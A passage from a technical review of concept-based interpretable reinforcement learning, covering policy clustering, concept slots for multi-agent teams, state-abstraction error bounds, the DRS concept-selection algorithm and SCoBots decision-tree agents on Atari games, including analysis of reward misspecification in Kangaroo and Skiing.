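None of the other 60 clusters he tested lowered the win rate by as much as five percentage points when removed. He also reports three clusters whose removal raised the win rate, which is hard to reconcile with a starting win rate of 100%. Cluster 16 evidently collects positions in which a careless move does a lot of damage, and the most common cluster does not. This can help an engineer decide which positions to examine first, but it doesn't show what the positions in cluster 16 have in common on the board.

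Other results make it doubtful that the clusters have stable meanings. When Pravetz ran K-means on the same data with different random starting points, the groupings had an adjusted Rand index of 0.21. This index is based on how many pairs of positions two groupings treat the same way, either together in both or apart in both. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Because the index ignores how the clusters are numbered, a value of 0.21 means that many positions were grouped with different positions from one run to the next. This contradicts Pravetz's conclusion, based on a normalised mutual information of 0.59, that the underlying structure is shared and only the labels are arbitrary. If a Go expert named all 64 clusters, many of the names would not fit the clusters from a second run.

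The opponent was also too weak for win rates to show much about strategy. One agent, trained to imitate GnuGo, put every position it met into a single cluster, so its action head got the same input throughout the game and had no information about where the stones were. It still won 98% of its games, while a random player won 3.5%.

Pravetz is mainly interested in transferring a policy from one agent to another. He pairs each cluster in the first agent with the most similar one in the second, using no cluster twice, and copies the rows of the table across without further training. Two of the six transfers worked, with win rates of 69.5% and 76.4%, against 9.2% when he copied the rows in their original order. The similarity of the paired clusters did not predict how well a transfer worked, although one would expect it to if paired clusters meant the same thing in both agents. Random pairings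 gave win rates from 0% to 96%. Pravetz describes a "blocking" cluster in one agent that matches a "blocking" cluster in the other, but this is an illustration, and he leaves pairing clusters with verbal descriptions to future work.

When he repeated the procedure on Breakout, it failed. The original agent, trained with PPO, earned 15.1 points per life, while its clustered version earned 0.3, the same as random play. In Breakout the right action depends on where the ball is heading, and K-means had grouped frames that look alike but need opposite actions. The original agent chose its actions well from the same internal numbers, so the clustering had removed information needed to choose the right action.

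### Other ways to divide up a network's activity

Giving each state exactly one cluster is a severe form of compression. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) describes K-means as one of several solutions to the same problem. Take a table A that holds a network's internal activity, with one row for each input. The aim is to find a short list of patterns C, and a table of weights U, so that adding up the patterns with those weights reproduces A as closely as possible. The methods differ in what they allow:

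- **K-means** gives each input a weight of 1 on a single pattern and 0 on the others.
- **Principal component analysis** allows any weights, but the patterns must be at right angles to one another.
- **Non-negative matrix factorisation** allows no negative numbers, so patterns can only add to each other and never cancel.
- **Sparse autoencoders** compute the weights with a learned function and allow only a few of them to differ from zero.

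With any of the last three, a Breakout frame could have separate weights for the ball's position and its direction, which a single cluster number cannot express. Pravetz did not try any of the three.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) applies non-negative matrix factorisation to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. In the layers studied, the network holds 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and the factorisation replaces them with a smaller set of weights per square. The researchers had also searched the network for chess concepts they had listed in advance, and they added the factorisation because it can reveal patterns they had not thought to look for. Someone then has to inspect the boards where a pattern is strong and decide what, if anything, it represents.

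That judgement can be tested. For images, *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* removes the parts of a picture that seem relevant to a concept and measures whether the network's activity moves away from that concept. In Go, the equivalent would be to remove the stones that supposedly make a position belong to cluster 16 and check whether the position leaves the cluster. A more direct test would be to show people examples from two clusters and ask them to sort new positions. If they can't, the clusters are components of the policy but not concepts that people recognise.

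### Concept slots for teams of agents

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, learn concepts without labels while the agents are still training. Their method, ELV, is for teams in which each agent sees only its own surroundings. Each agent's network has 16 slots. As in Balloch's world model, each slot blends a "present" vector and an "absent" vector according to a probability p:

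slot value = p · present + (1 − p) · absent

The network reweights the slot values, adds them up and applies a linear formula to get the action values Q. The weights depend on a summary of all the agents' concepts, so understanding one agent's decision requires some information about its teammates.

Because no one labels the slots, Sun and colleagues give them content by adding three tasks to the usual training. A decoder must reconstruct the agent's observation from its slots, a second network must reconstruct the full state of the game from the whole team's slots, and a third must predict the next slot values from the current ones and the action. The third network's prediction error also serves as a bonus reward, which fades during training. This bonus sends agents towards situations where their concepts change unexpectedly, whereas the bonus in CDE rewards concepts that the policy already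 reconstructs well.

The teams played a foraging game and battles from the video game StarCraft II. ELV matched or beat the methods it was compared with, most clearly in the hardest battles. In one of these battles, the full method won more than 90% of games, while a version without the bonus reward got stuck with a poor strategy. Reducing the slots from 16 to 8 made the policy easier to inspect but sharply lowered performance in that battle.

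Each slot holds a vector of 16 numbers, so together the slots hold 256, while the hidden layer they come from has only 64. The size of the slot layer therefore does not force the network to simplify its representation.

Sun and colleagues name the slots after training by measuring how strongly the decoder's reconstruction of each part of the observation responds to each slot. An algorithm then matches each part to a different slot to maximize the total response. In a battle between three Stalkers and five Zealots, this named 11 of the 16 slots, including "movement direction", "self-state", "teammate 1 monitoring" and one "tracking" slot for each enemy.

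These names come from the observation format, which its designers had already divided into enemies, teammates and the agent itself. A name such as "enemy unit 1 tracking" identifies the part of the input most closely tied to the slot, but not what the slot records about that enemy, which might be its distance, its health, whether it is alive, or some mixture. The matching also assigns all 11 names even if some links are weak.

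Sun and colleagues followed the slot for enemy 1 through one episode of one agent. Its activation fell as the enemy moved away, rose again when the enemy came close, and dropped when the enemy died at step 64. This fits a concept like "enemy 1 is alive and near", which is more specific and more useful than the assigned name. Confirming this would take many more episodes.

They also forced the probability p of single slots to 0 or 1 for whole games. Without interference the team won every game.

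| Assigned name | Win rate at p = 0 | Win rate at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Enemy 2 | 60% | 60% |
| Enemy 3 | 0% | 30% |
| Enemy 4 | 60% | 70% |
| Enemy 5 | 70% | 80% |
| Self-state | 0% | 60% |
| Movement direction | 10% | 70% |
| Teammate 2 | 90% | 90% |

Each figure comes from ten games, so one game changes it by ten percentage points. The large differences are real enough to need explaining. All five enemies are the same type of unit, yet the team lost every game when the slot for enemy 3 was off and won seven out of ten when the slot for enemy 5 was off. The team may attack its enemies in a fixed order, so that some matter more than others, or the slot for enemy 3 may carry information that its name doesn't describe. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

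Part of the reason is that setting p does not fix a slot's content. The network computes both the "present" and the "absent" vector from what the agent has seen so far, so a slot forced to "absent" still changes over time. Setting "door open" to 1 in the door example had one definite meaning, whereas forcing a slot on here replaces one changing vector with another. The effect on the win rate shows that the team depends on the slot, but not what the team uses it for.

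### Imitating a policy, and rules in plain language

Distillation can make the action head easier to train. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) combines it with concepts. An expert policy can label any number of states with actions without human effort, so the action head does not have to learn by trial and error. But the expert cannot provide names for the concepts, because its hidden units are unnamed. Imitation also cannot make up for concepts that lack the necessary information. The clustered Breakout policies were trained by behaviour cloning and reproduced little more than how often each action occurs.

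Language models can provide a bottleneck made of sentences. Tec, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning*, built such a policy for agencies that have to ration resources such as public heat warnings or wearable monitors for patients. At each step, a program describes the state in words, and a language model writes several candidate rules, such as issuing a warning when the heat index is above 105°F if at least three warnings remain for the season. A small network trained with SAC picks one rule, and the language model turns it into an action and an explanation. The language model also grades the rule, and the reward combines this grade with the results in the environment. Using small models such as GPT-4o mini, the method performed about as well as ordinary deep reinforcement learning, and people in a survey rated its explanations as better.

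Unlike cluster 16, the heat rule is something anyone can understand and check against a thermometer. Yet the rule may not be the whole reason for the action. In the language-model policy that Tec and colleagues start from, the model receives the state description and its own earlier reasoning along with the rule when it chooses an action, so it could act on something the rule omits. They therefore ask whether a reader could predict the best action from each rule, though during training the language model answers that question. The choice among the candidate rules is also opaque. An official can see from the chosen rule why a heat index of 107°F calls for a warning, but the reason for picking that rule over a stricter one is in the network's weights.

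## Choosing which concepts a policy needs

Designers often have more candidate concepts than they can use. For Pong alone, Raman and colleagues list 228 yes/no concepts, such as whether the ball's horizontal velocity is below −1. Each concept adds a value to label and a name for the reader to check, but leaving out one that the policy needs can ruin it by merging states that require opposite actions, as happened with Pravetz's clusters in Breakout. Raman and colleagues select concepts automatically using the theory of state abstraction, which describes this kind of failure precisely.

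### Concepts as groups of states

A state abstraction sorts states into groups and treats each group as a single state. Any set of yes/no concepts does this. If two states have the same concept values, the action head receives the same input in both, so it must respond the same way.

This does no harm if the states call for the same response. To measure how far apart two states are, compare their action values under the best possible policy, written Q*:

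D(s, s′) = the largest value of |Q*(s, a) − Q*(s′, a)| over all actions a

This is the Q-distance between s and s′. The abstraction error ε of a concept set is the largest Q-distance between any two states that share all their concept values. It is 0 if every action has the same value in all such states. A single pair with a large Q-distance can make ε large, even if the agent almost never visits those two states.

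Raman and colleagues illustrate this with four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4, so that state 4 is next to state 1. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in state 1 or state 3, and nothing in the other two. At every step it can move left, stay or move right. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

An agent that knows the state's number should stay in state 1 or 3, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From state 2 or 4, it should move to a neighbouring state, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The average over the four states is 9.5.

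Suppose the policy receives only one concept. If the concept is "the number is odd", the groups are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The agent can stay when it is in state 1 or 3 and move right when it is in state 2 or 4, so it loses nothing. If the concept is "the number is divisible by three", the groups are {3} and {1, 2, 4}. The agent can stay in state 3, but it has to take the same action in the other three states. Staying would keep it in state 2 or 4 if it was there, so it does better to move right, even though this means leaving state 1.

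| Starting state | Value with "odd" | Value with "divisible by three" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19 |
| Average | 9.5 | 9.07 |

Moving left instead gives the same average. For "odd", ε is 0, because states 1 and 3 have identical action values and so do states 2 and 4. For "divisible by three", the merged pairs that differ most in action value are state 1 with state 2 and state 1 with state 4. Staying for one step and then acting optimally is worth 10 in state 1 but 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 in states 2 and 4, so ε is 1.9.

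### A guarantee, and how little it promises

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, a revision of a 2016 conference paper, prove a limit on how much value merging can cost. If an agent solves the merged problem perfectly and uses the solution in the original environment, then from every starting state

lost value ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

The proof has three steps:

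1. In the merged problem, each group's rewards and transitions are weighted averages over its members. This can shift an action's value by up to ε at each step, and the discounted shifts add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).
2. The agent may therefore overrate one action by this amount and underrate the best action by the same amount. A single choice can cost it up to 2ε/(1 − γ).
3. The agent can make such a mistake at every step. Adding up the discounted losses divides by 1 − γ once more.

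For "odd", the bound is 0, which matches the actual loss. For "divisible by three", it is 2 × 1.9/0.01 = 380. No state in the ring has a value above 10, and the largest actual loss is 0.9, from state 1, so this bound is too loose to be informative.

Abel and colleagues point out that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound becomes useless once it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the highest value any state can have. That happens when ε reaches (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. Action values can be as high as 100 at γ = 0.99, so those of merged states would have to agree to within 0.005% of that range for the bound to be useful.

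A better proof would not remove the problem entirely, because some ways of merging states do lose this much. *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) gives an example with two groups of states. The first group contains a state A with reward 0 and many states that give a reward of −2 and then lead to A. The second contains a state B and many states that give a reward of 2 and then lead to B. In B, the agent can either move to A with no penalty or take a penalty to stay. Moving is always the right choice. But if every state in a group counts equally, A's group appears to give −2 at every step and B's group appears to give 2. At γ = 0.9, the agent will then accept a penalty of almost 36 at every step to stay in B, although the true values within each group differ by only 2.

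The agent spends nearly all its time in A and B, so it would choose correctly if each state were weighted by how often the agent visits it. Van Roy shows that this weighting removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the bound, though he knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find such a solution in general. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States* (2019) gives a learning algorithm whose loss from merging grows only in proportion to ε times the number of steps in an episode. For the ring, with a horizon of about ten steps, that product is roughly 19, still nearly twice what an agent can earn.

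The actual loss depends on the task as well as on ε. In experiments with γ = 0.95, Abel and colleagues merged states in Taxi, a grid world in which the agent picks up passengers and takes them to their destinations. Merging states with Q-distances up to about 0.02 did not reduce reward, but reward fell sharply at slightly larger distances because the agent had lost information it needed to complete the task. In a randomly generated environment with many nearly optimal policies, reward declined gradually.

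### Why sharing a best action is not enough

A less demanding rule merges states that have the same best action. A CartPole agent should push right whether the pole leans slightly or badly to the right, so the rule merges these two states even though their values are very different. This is sufficient if the action head copies an expert's actions, because the head needs only one correct action per group. The rule can fail if the agent has to learn from reward.

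*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) uses a two-move game to show that merging states with a shared best action can lead an agent to a worse plan. On the first move, action A gives a reward of 0 and leads to a good state, while action B gives 1 and leads to a poor one. On the second move, either action gives 3 in the good state, while in the poor state A gives 0 and B gives 1. The best plan is A and then B, for a total of 3. B is a best action in both second-move states, but an agent that has merged them can't distinguish where the two first moves lead. It picks B first for the immediate reward of 1 and ends up with a total of 2.

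In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman compare five rules for merging states. Merging states with equal optimal action values is safe for planning and for Q-learning, a standard method that learns action values from experience. Merging states that share only a best action is safe for neither, although Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search for a policy directly may still work. PPO is closer to these methods, particularly if its critic receives the full state and can tell good states from poor ones.

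### Selection as an optimisation problem

Decision-Relevant Selection, or DRS, is the algorithm that Raman and colleagues built on this theory. It takes a list of candidate concepts and a budget k, and looks for the k concepts that best separate states with different action values. For every pair of states, Y is 1 if at least one selected concept differs between them and 0 otherwise. DRS maximises

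Σ D(s, s′) · Y(s, s′)

over all pairs, so the penalty for leaving a pair merged is its Q-distance. It must also separate at least a share ρ of the pairs whose best actions differ. In the ring, "odd" separates four pairs with a Q-distance of 1.9 each, for a total of 7.6. "Divisible by three" separates state 3 from the other three states, but states 3 and 1 have a Q-distance of 0, so its total is only 3.8. With a budget of one concept, DRS picks "odd".

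Ranking concepts individually would ignore their overlap. In CartPole, two nearly identical thresholds on the pole's angle could both score well, although the second adds almost nothing to the first. DRS counts each pair only once, so a redundant concept adds nothing to the score.

Raman and colleagues prove that one version of DRS finds the smallest ε possible for the budget. This version sets ρ to 0 and must separate pairs strictly in order of Q-distance, largest first. In their experiments, they set ρ to 0.75 and dropped the ordering rule because it was too pessimistic. Restoring the rule lowered reward in CartPole. The proof therefore doesn't cover the algorithm they tested, so the evidence for that algorithm is experimental.

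Finding the best concept set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Raman and colleagues prove this by starting from a known hard problem, choosing k sets that together cover items with the greatest total value. For each item, they create a "left" state and a "right" state, and the agent earns the item's value if it picks the matching action. For each set, they create a concept that tells left from right only for the items in that set. If no chosen concept separates an item's two states, the agent is right half the time, so it earns half the item's value on average. Choosing the best k concepts is then the same as choosing the best k sets, so the problem is hard even when every concept is accurate and Q* is known.

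In practice, DRS considers only states that a trained policy visits. The 228 concepts in Pong allow 2²²⁸ combinations of values, but 200,000 steps of play produced only 1,951 of them. Selection took less than ten minutes in every environment. In Pong, doubling the number of candidate concepts by adding redundant ones increased the time by 23%.

This shortcut requires a policy already trained on the task and a network trained to estimate that policy's action values. Engineers can therefore use DRS to replace an opaque policy with a readable one, but not to find out in advance which concepts a new task will need. The policy doesn't have to be very good. In MiniGrid, DRS still selected concepts that gave optimal reward when the initial policy had trained for only 100,000 steps. In theory, errors in the value estimates matter more. If they can be as large as δ, ε can rise by up to 4δ. At γ =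 0.9, even a δ of 0.1 adds 80 to the bound on lost value.

As in behaviour cloning, the recorded play covers only the states that a skilled policy visits. In CartPole, the cart's position may matter in few of these states. DRS could then drop the position concepts, and a less skilled concept policy would be unable to detect when the cart drifts towards the edge.

### When concept predictors make mistakes

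DRS counts two states as separated if at least one selected concept differs between them, even if the predictor for that concept is often wrong. A variant, DRS-log, replaces this yes/no test with a probability of separation based on each predictor's accuracy. Suppose only one selected concept distinguishes two states, and its predictor is 85% accurate. If a second concept with the same accuracy also distinguishes them, and the errors are independent, the chance that every distinguishing predictor is wrong in a given state falls from 15% to about 2%. DRS-log can therefore favour some overlap between concepts that would be redundant under DRS.

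No selection method can guarantee a small ε if errors fall in the worst places. Raman and colleagues consider an adversary who may flip each concept in a small share of states, as long as the concept's overall accuracy stays the same. The adversary finds the two states with the largest Q-distance and, in one of them, flips every selected concept that differs between the two. Both states then have the same selected concept values, so ε is as large as it can be. In an environment with a million states, this is possible even if every predictor is 99.9999% accurate.

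In the ring, flipping "odd" in state 1 groups that state with 2 and 4. This produces the same groups as "divisible by three", so ε rises from 0 to 1.9, while the average value falls only from 9.5 to 9.07. The impossibility result is thus about the worst case and doesn't predict typical performance. It also shows that an average accuracy figure is not enough, because the effect of an error depends on whether the action is critical in that state.

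### Results in five environments

Raman and colleagues tested DRS in CartPole, MiniGrid, Pong, Boxing and a blood-glucose task, with a budget of a quarter of the candidate concepts. That meant 3 of 12 in CartPole, 11 of 44 in MiniGrid and 57 of 228 in Pong. They compared it with three simpler methods:

- **Random** picks concepts by chance.
- **Variance** picks the concepts that come closest to being true half the time.
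- **Greedy** picks the concepts that, taken one at a time, leave the least variation in action values among the states where the concept is true and among those where it is false.

With perfectly accurate concepts, DRS earned more than the best of these methods in four environments:

| Environment | Gain over the best simpler method |
|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% |
| Glucose | 44% |
| MiniGrid | 28% |
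| Boxing | 5% |

These are relative gains. Raman and colleagues scale reward from 0 to 100, so a gain of 159% in CartPole means the best of the simpler methods scored at most 39. Part of the gap therefore comes from how badly the alternatives did with only three concepts.

DRS performed poorly in Pong with perfect concepts. With learned predictors, it earned the highest reward in Pong, MiniGrid and Boxing, and beat the alternatives in CartPole by at least 58%. Raman and colleagues attribute the improvement in Pong to the selected concepts making better use of uncertainty. Perfect concepts are zeros and ones, but the predictors' raw scores can also indicate how far the ball is from a threshold. If the policy used this extra information, it did well partly because of leakage.

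The concepts DRS chose in MiniGrid show what it considers relevant:

| Group of concepts | Selected on average | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's direction | 3 | 4 |
| Agent's position | 3 | 10 |
| Obstacles next to the agent | 2 | 8 |
| Door's position | 1 | 10 |
| Key's position | 1 | 10 |
| Door open or closed | 1 | 2 |

Three of the four direction concepts are enough, because an agent that faces none of those three directions must face the fourth. One of the two door concepts is enough for the same reason. The Variance and Greedy methods selected no direction concepts. A plausible reason is that turning around changes which action is best but barely changes the agent's distance from its goal, so direction explains little of the overall variation in action values.

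The selection is efficient but not necessarily easy to read. The two obstacle concepts cover only the left and upper sides of the agent, whereas a person designing the list would probably have included all four sides or none.

The glucose task is a simulation of type 1 diabetes, although Raman and colleagues call it a "real-world healthcare" environment. Every five simulated minutes, the policy receives six numbers, including the patient's blood glucose and recent insulin, and chooses a dose. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes the underlying model of the body. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration accepted an earlier version in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of automated insulin delivery. However, according to *Diabetes Technology*, good performance in simulation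 does not guarantee good performance in people. The task is easy in one respect, since the predictors make no errors when the concepts are thresholds on numbers the policy already receives.

### Comparison with a hand-picked list

Raman and colleagues also asked whether automatic selection could match human choices. They used the bird photographs on which Koh and colleagues had tested the original concept bottlenecks. The full dataset has 312 attributes, and most researchers use a standard subset of 112. With a budget of 112 attributes, DRS, DRS-log and Variance all selected exactly that subset. With a budget of 80, they came within 0.6% of the standard subset's performance.

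The standard subset was chosen by how common each attribute is, not by an expert's judgement about which attributes matter, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. According to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), researchers first give every photograph of a species the same labels by majority vote, then remove any attribute present in fewer than 10 of the 200 species. An attribute that is rarely true has low variance, so keeping the 112 attributes with the highest variance should reproduce this filter almost automatically.

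The majority vote also makes the selection problem easier. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) points out that the vote introduces artefacts, since a bird photographed from behind gets the same labels as one photographed from the front. Because all birds of a species share the same labels, eight well-chosen yes/no attributes could in principle tell all 200 species apart, as they allow 256 combinations. A budget of 80 or 112 attributes is far above that minimum, so this comparison hardly tests whether DRS can find the few concepts a decision depends on. The CartPole result, with three concepts out of twelve, is a much harder test.

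## Relations between objects and decision trees in the SCoBots agents

A selection method can only pick concepts from its list of candidates, and a list that describes each object separately often lacks the most useful ones. In Pong, for example, the right move depends on whether the ball is above or below the agent's paddle. The policy needs the difference between their heights, because neither height alone determines the move.

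A decision tree can't compute the difference between the ball's vertical position and the paddle's, as a neural network can in its hidden units, because each of the tree's tests compares one quantity with a fixed threshold. In Atari Pong the paddle is 16 pixels tall and moves over a range of 156 pixels. A tree that receives the difference as an input needs one test, while a tree that receives only the two positions needs about 19. Nine of these divide the paddle's range into about ten bands, and the other ten test the ball's position, once in each band.

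*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., NeurIPS 2024) introduces Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. These agents play Atari games using concepts that include relations between objects, and they choose actions with a decision tree.

### From frames to objects to relations

The policy has three stages:

action = ρ(μ(ω(s)))

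- The object extractor ω turns the latest frames into a list of objects. Each has a class (such as "ball"), a present and a previous position, a size, an orientation and a colour.
- The relation extractor μ applies a fixed set of functions to these objects. They include the distance between two objects (horizontal, vertical or straight-line), an object's speed and velocity, and an intersection function that finds the point on one object's path closest to another object.
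- The action selector ρ picks the action from the results. It can also receive the objects' own properties, if the designer lets them through.

Together, ω and μ form the concept predictor g, and ρ is the action head f. The functions in μ are ordinary formulas and aren't trained, so a value named "vertical distance from ball to paddle" is correct whenever the two positions are correct, and training on reward can't change what it means.

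People can guide a SCoBots agent through concept pruning, which removes objects, properties, functions or joystick actions they consider irrelevant. They can also use a concept-based reward, which adds a weighted sum of concept values to the game's own reward. For example, it can penalize the agent in proportion to the distance between paddle and ball.

### Distilling the action head with VIPER

The action selector starts as a ReLU network with two layers of 64 units, trained on reward with PPO. Any ReLU network can be rewritten exactly as a decision tree, but Delfosse and colleagues train a new tree to imitate the network. They use VIPER, an algorithm from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018). Training trees directly on reward is difficult. An older method that does this reached only 104 of 200 points in CartPole after 200,000 episodes.

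VIPER follows the DAgger loop, with a decision tree as the student. Once the expert has labelled the states from the latest round of play, VIPER continues as follows:

1. Draw a new training set from all the data so far, picking each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a), where the minimum is over all actions.
2. Fit a decision tree to the new set. At each node, the fitting algorithm looks for the quantity and threshold that best separate the expert's actions.
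3. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best in validation.

The weight in step 1 is the reward lost by taking the worst action instead of the best one. Suppose the two pushes in CartPole are worth 99 and 98 when the pole is upright, and 90 and 5 when it is about to fall. The weights are then 1 and 85, so the dangerous state appears 85 times as often in the tree's training data, and errors there count for more.

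PPO doesn't produce action values, so VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. If the network assigns two actions probabilities of 98% and 2%, the weight is ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.9. At 55% and 45%, it is 0.2. The weight measures how sure the network is, which can differ from how much the choice of action affects the return.

Bastani and colleagues also give an example in which agreement with the expert poorly predicts reward. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor, with a prize behind a door near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The expert walks left and goes through the door. A student that always walks left disagrees with the expert only at the door but earns nothing, while a student that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward.

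In Atari Pong, where a perfect score is 21, VIPER's weighting made the trees much smaller. VIPER needed 127 nodes to score 20 points and 769 to score 21, while DAgger needed 3,459 and 7,967. VIPER's trees are probably still this large partly because the state in this experiment listed positions and velocities but not distances between objects. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that smaller trees can earn the same reward as VIPER's.

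A small tree can be checked and repaired. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. The tree played perfectly in 50 test games, but a logic solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball. They added one node at the top of the tree, and the solver then proved in under five seconds that the policy never loses.

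Harder tasks produce trees too large to read in full. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees 15 levels deep have about 1,800 tests per agent. The most frequently tested quantity is a relation, the distance to the nearest target, but it accounts for only 18% of the tests. Printed trees can also look simpler than the policies they represent. *ReShap* (2026) prints its trees cut to a depth of three, while its scores come from the full trees. Delfosse and colleagues likewise explain single decisions by printing the path through the tree, and they propose shallower trees as future work.

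### Scores in nine Atari games

Delfosse and colleagues trained their agents for 20 million frames on each of nine games, with three random seeds per game. They compared these agents with ones that process the images with a convolutional network, the usual design for Atari. "Guided" agents used pruned concepts and, in some games, received extra rewards.

| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Convolutional network | Human |
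|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

The SCoBots paper concludes that SCoBots do at least as well as the convolutional agents in all nine games and slightly better in five: Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis. In Boxing, only the unguided agent did better. The guided agent scored 21 points less than the convolutional network, possibly because the pruning had removed every concept that describes motion, including the boxers' previous positions.

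The comparison also favours SCoBots because their object positions came from OCAtari, a program that reads them from the game's memory, while the convolutional agents had to learn to find objects. They had little time to learn this, since twenty million frames is a tenth of the usual training for Atari. Scores also depend on the version of the games. In Kangaroo, the convolutional agent scored 13,297 in the older version but 790 in the newer one, which repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. The results show that a policy restricted to relations and a tree can play these games, but not that it would match a convolutional network given enough training.

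### The opponent's paddle

In Pong, the unguided agent scored 17.2 out of 21. When Delfosse and colleagues followed the path behind a decision in its tree, they found that the decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made surprisingly little use of the ball. One of the tests printed on the *Scobots Poster* checks whether the opponent's paddle is more than 24 pixels from the agent's own, and three others concern the ball.

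An agent can play Pong by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball because the game moves that paddle up or down to follow the ball. If the agent's paddle is at height 100, the ball at 130 and the opponent's paddle at 128, moving towards the ball and moving towards the opponent's height are the same action. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The correlation between the two heights was 99.6%.

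One proposed explanation is that the agent came to depend on the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, which makes its position less reliable. This fits agents that see pixels better than it fits SCoBots, which got object positions from the game's memory.

The strong correlation between the positions of the opponent's paddle and the ball can also mislead a person reading the tree, so the interpretation was tested on two altered games. In one, the opponent is invisible but still plays, and in the other, it stops moving after returning the ball. With the opponent hidden, both SCoBots and convolutional agents fell to the level of random play. Heat maps of the convolutional agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play, but the maps did not show that the agents were using the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball was.

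Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining. The new agent scored 17.5 in the ordinary game and could also play when the opponent was hidden. Bastani and colleagues had already shown, without remarking on it, that an agent can do without information about the opponent. Their perfect 769-node tree received information about the ball and its own paddle but not about the opponent.

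The problem can also be fixed without removing the opponent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) kept the opponent in view but blacked out everything in the image except the objects, then trained a convolutional network on the result. Agents trained on these masked images, on ordinary images, and on a plain list of object properties all scored 21 in the original game.

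| Input | Opponent stops moving | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | −4.4 | not reported |
| Images with only the objects left | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| List of object properties | −21.0 | −20.9 |

The list, the format closest to SCoBots, did worst. Blüml and colleagues explain that a convolutional network compares nearby pixels first, and when the ball meets the agent's paddle, the opponent is across the screen. In a list, all objects are equally close, so the agent can use the opponent's height as easily as the ball's. Turning images into named numbers made this shortcut easier to learn, but also made it possible to see.

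### Rewards written from concepts

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. But the game gives points for punching monkeys, and an agent can score more by staying on the bottom floor than by climbing. The convolutional and unguided agents learned to do this and never completed the level. Here the agents did maximise their reward, but the game's designers had rewarded something other than the rescue.

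Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey, and the guided agent completed the level. They describe this reward as based on the distance to the joey, but their code in effect specifies the route through the level by rewarding the kangaroo for moving left on even-numbered floors and right on odd-numbered ones, with a smaller reward for moving up. They also removed 10 of the 18 joystick actions, including every one that combines a direction with the fire button.

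Skiing is difficult for a different reason. The player loses a few points at every step, which is meant to encourage speed, but the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end. An agent then has to work out which of thousands of earlier moves mattered. The convolutional and unguided agents both averaged −23,004, worse than random play at −17,098.

Delfosse and colleagues first tried to help the agent by rewarding it according to its distance from the two flags of the next gate, but it learned to stop between them and stay there. After they added a reward for speed, the guided agent averaged −6,530. They call this a human score, but it is 83% on their own scale, where random play is 0% and human play is 100%, and results varied widely between seeds.

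In Pong, a beginner rarely scores because only a shot off the last few pixels of the paddle's edge is steep enough to beat the opponent. A random agent needed about 2,230 steps to reach its first point. Adding a concept-based reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball reduced this to about 820, and also stopped the trained agents from depending on the opponent's paddle.

These experiments show that named concepts make it easy to write a new reward, but not that an agent needs a bottleneck to benefit from that reward. The Kangaroo reward is a few lines of code that read the kangaroo's position. A convolutional agent could have trained on it just as well, but Delfosse and colleagues did not run that comparison.

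### Noisy positions and missing relations

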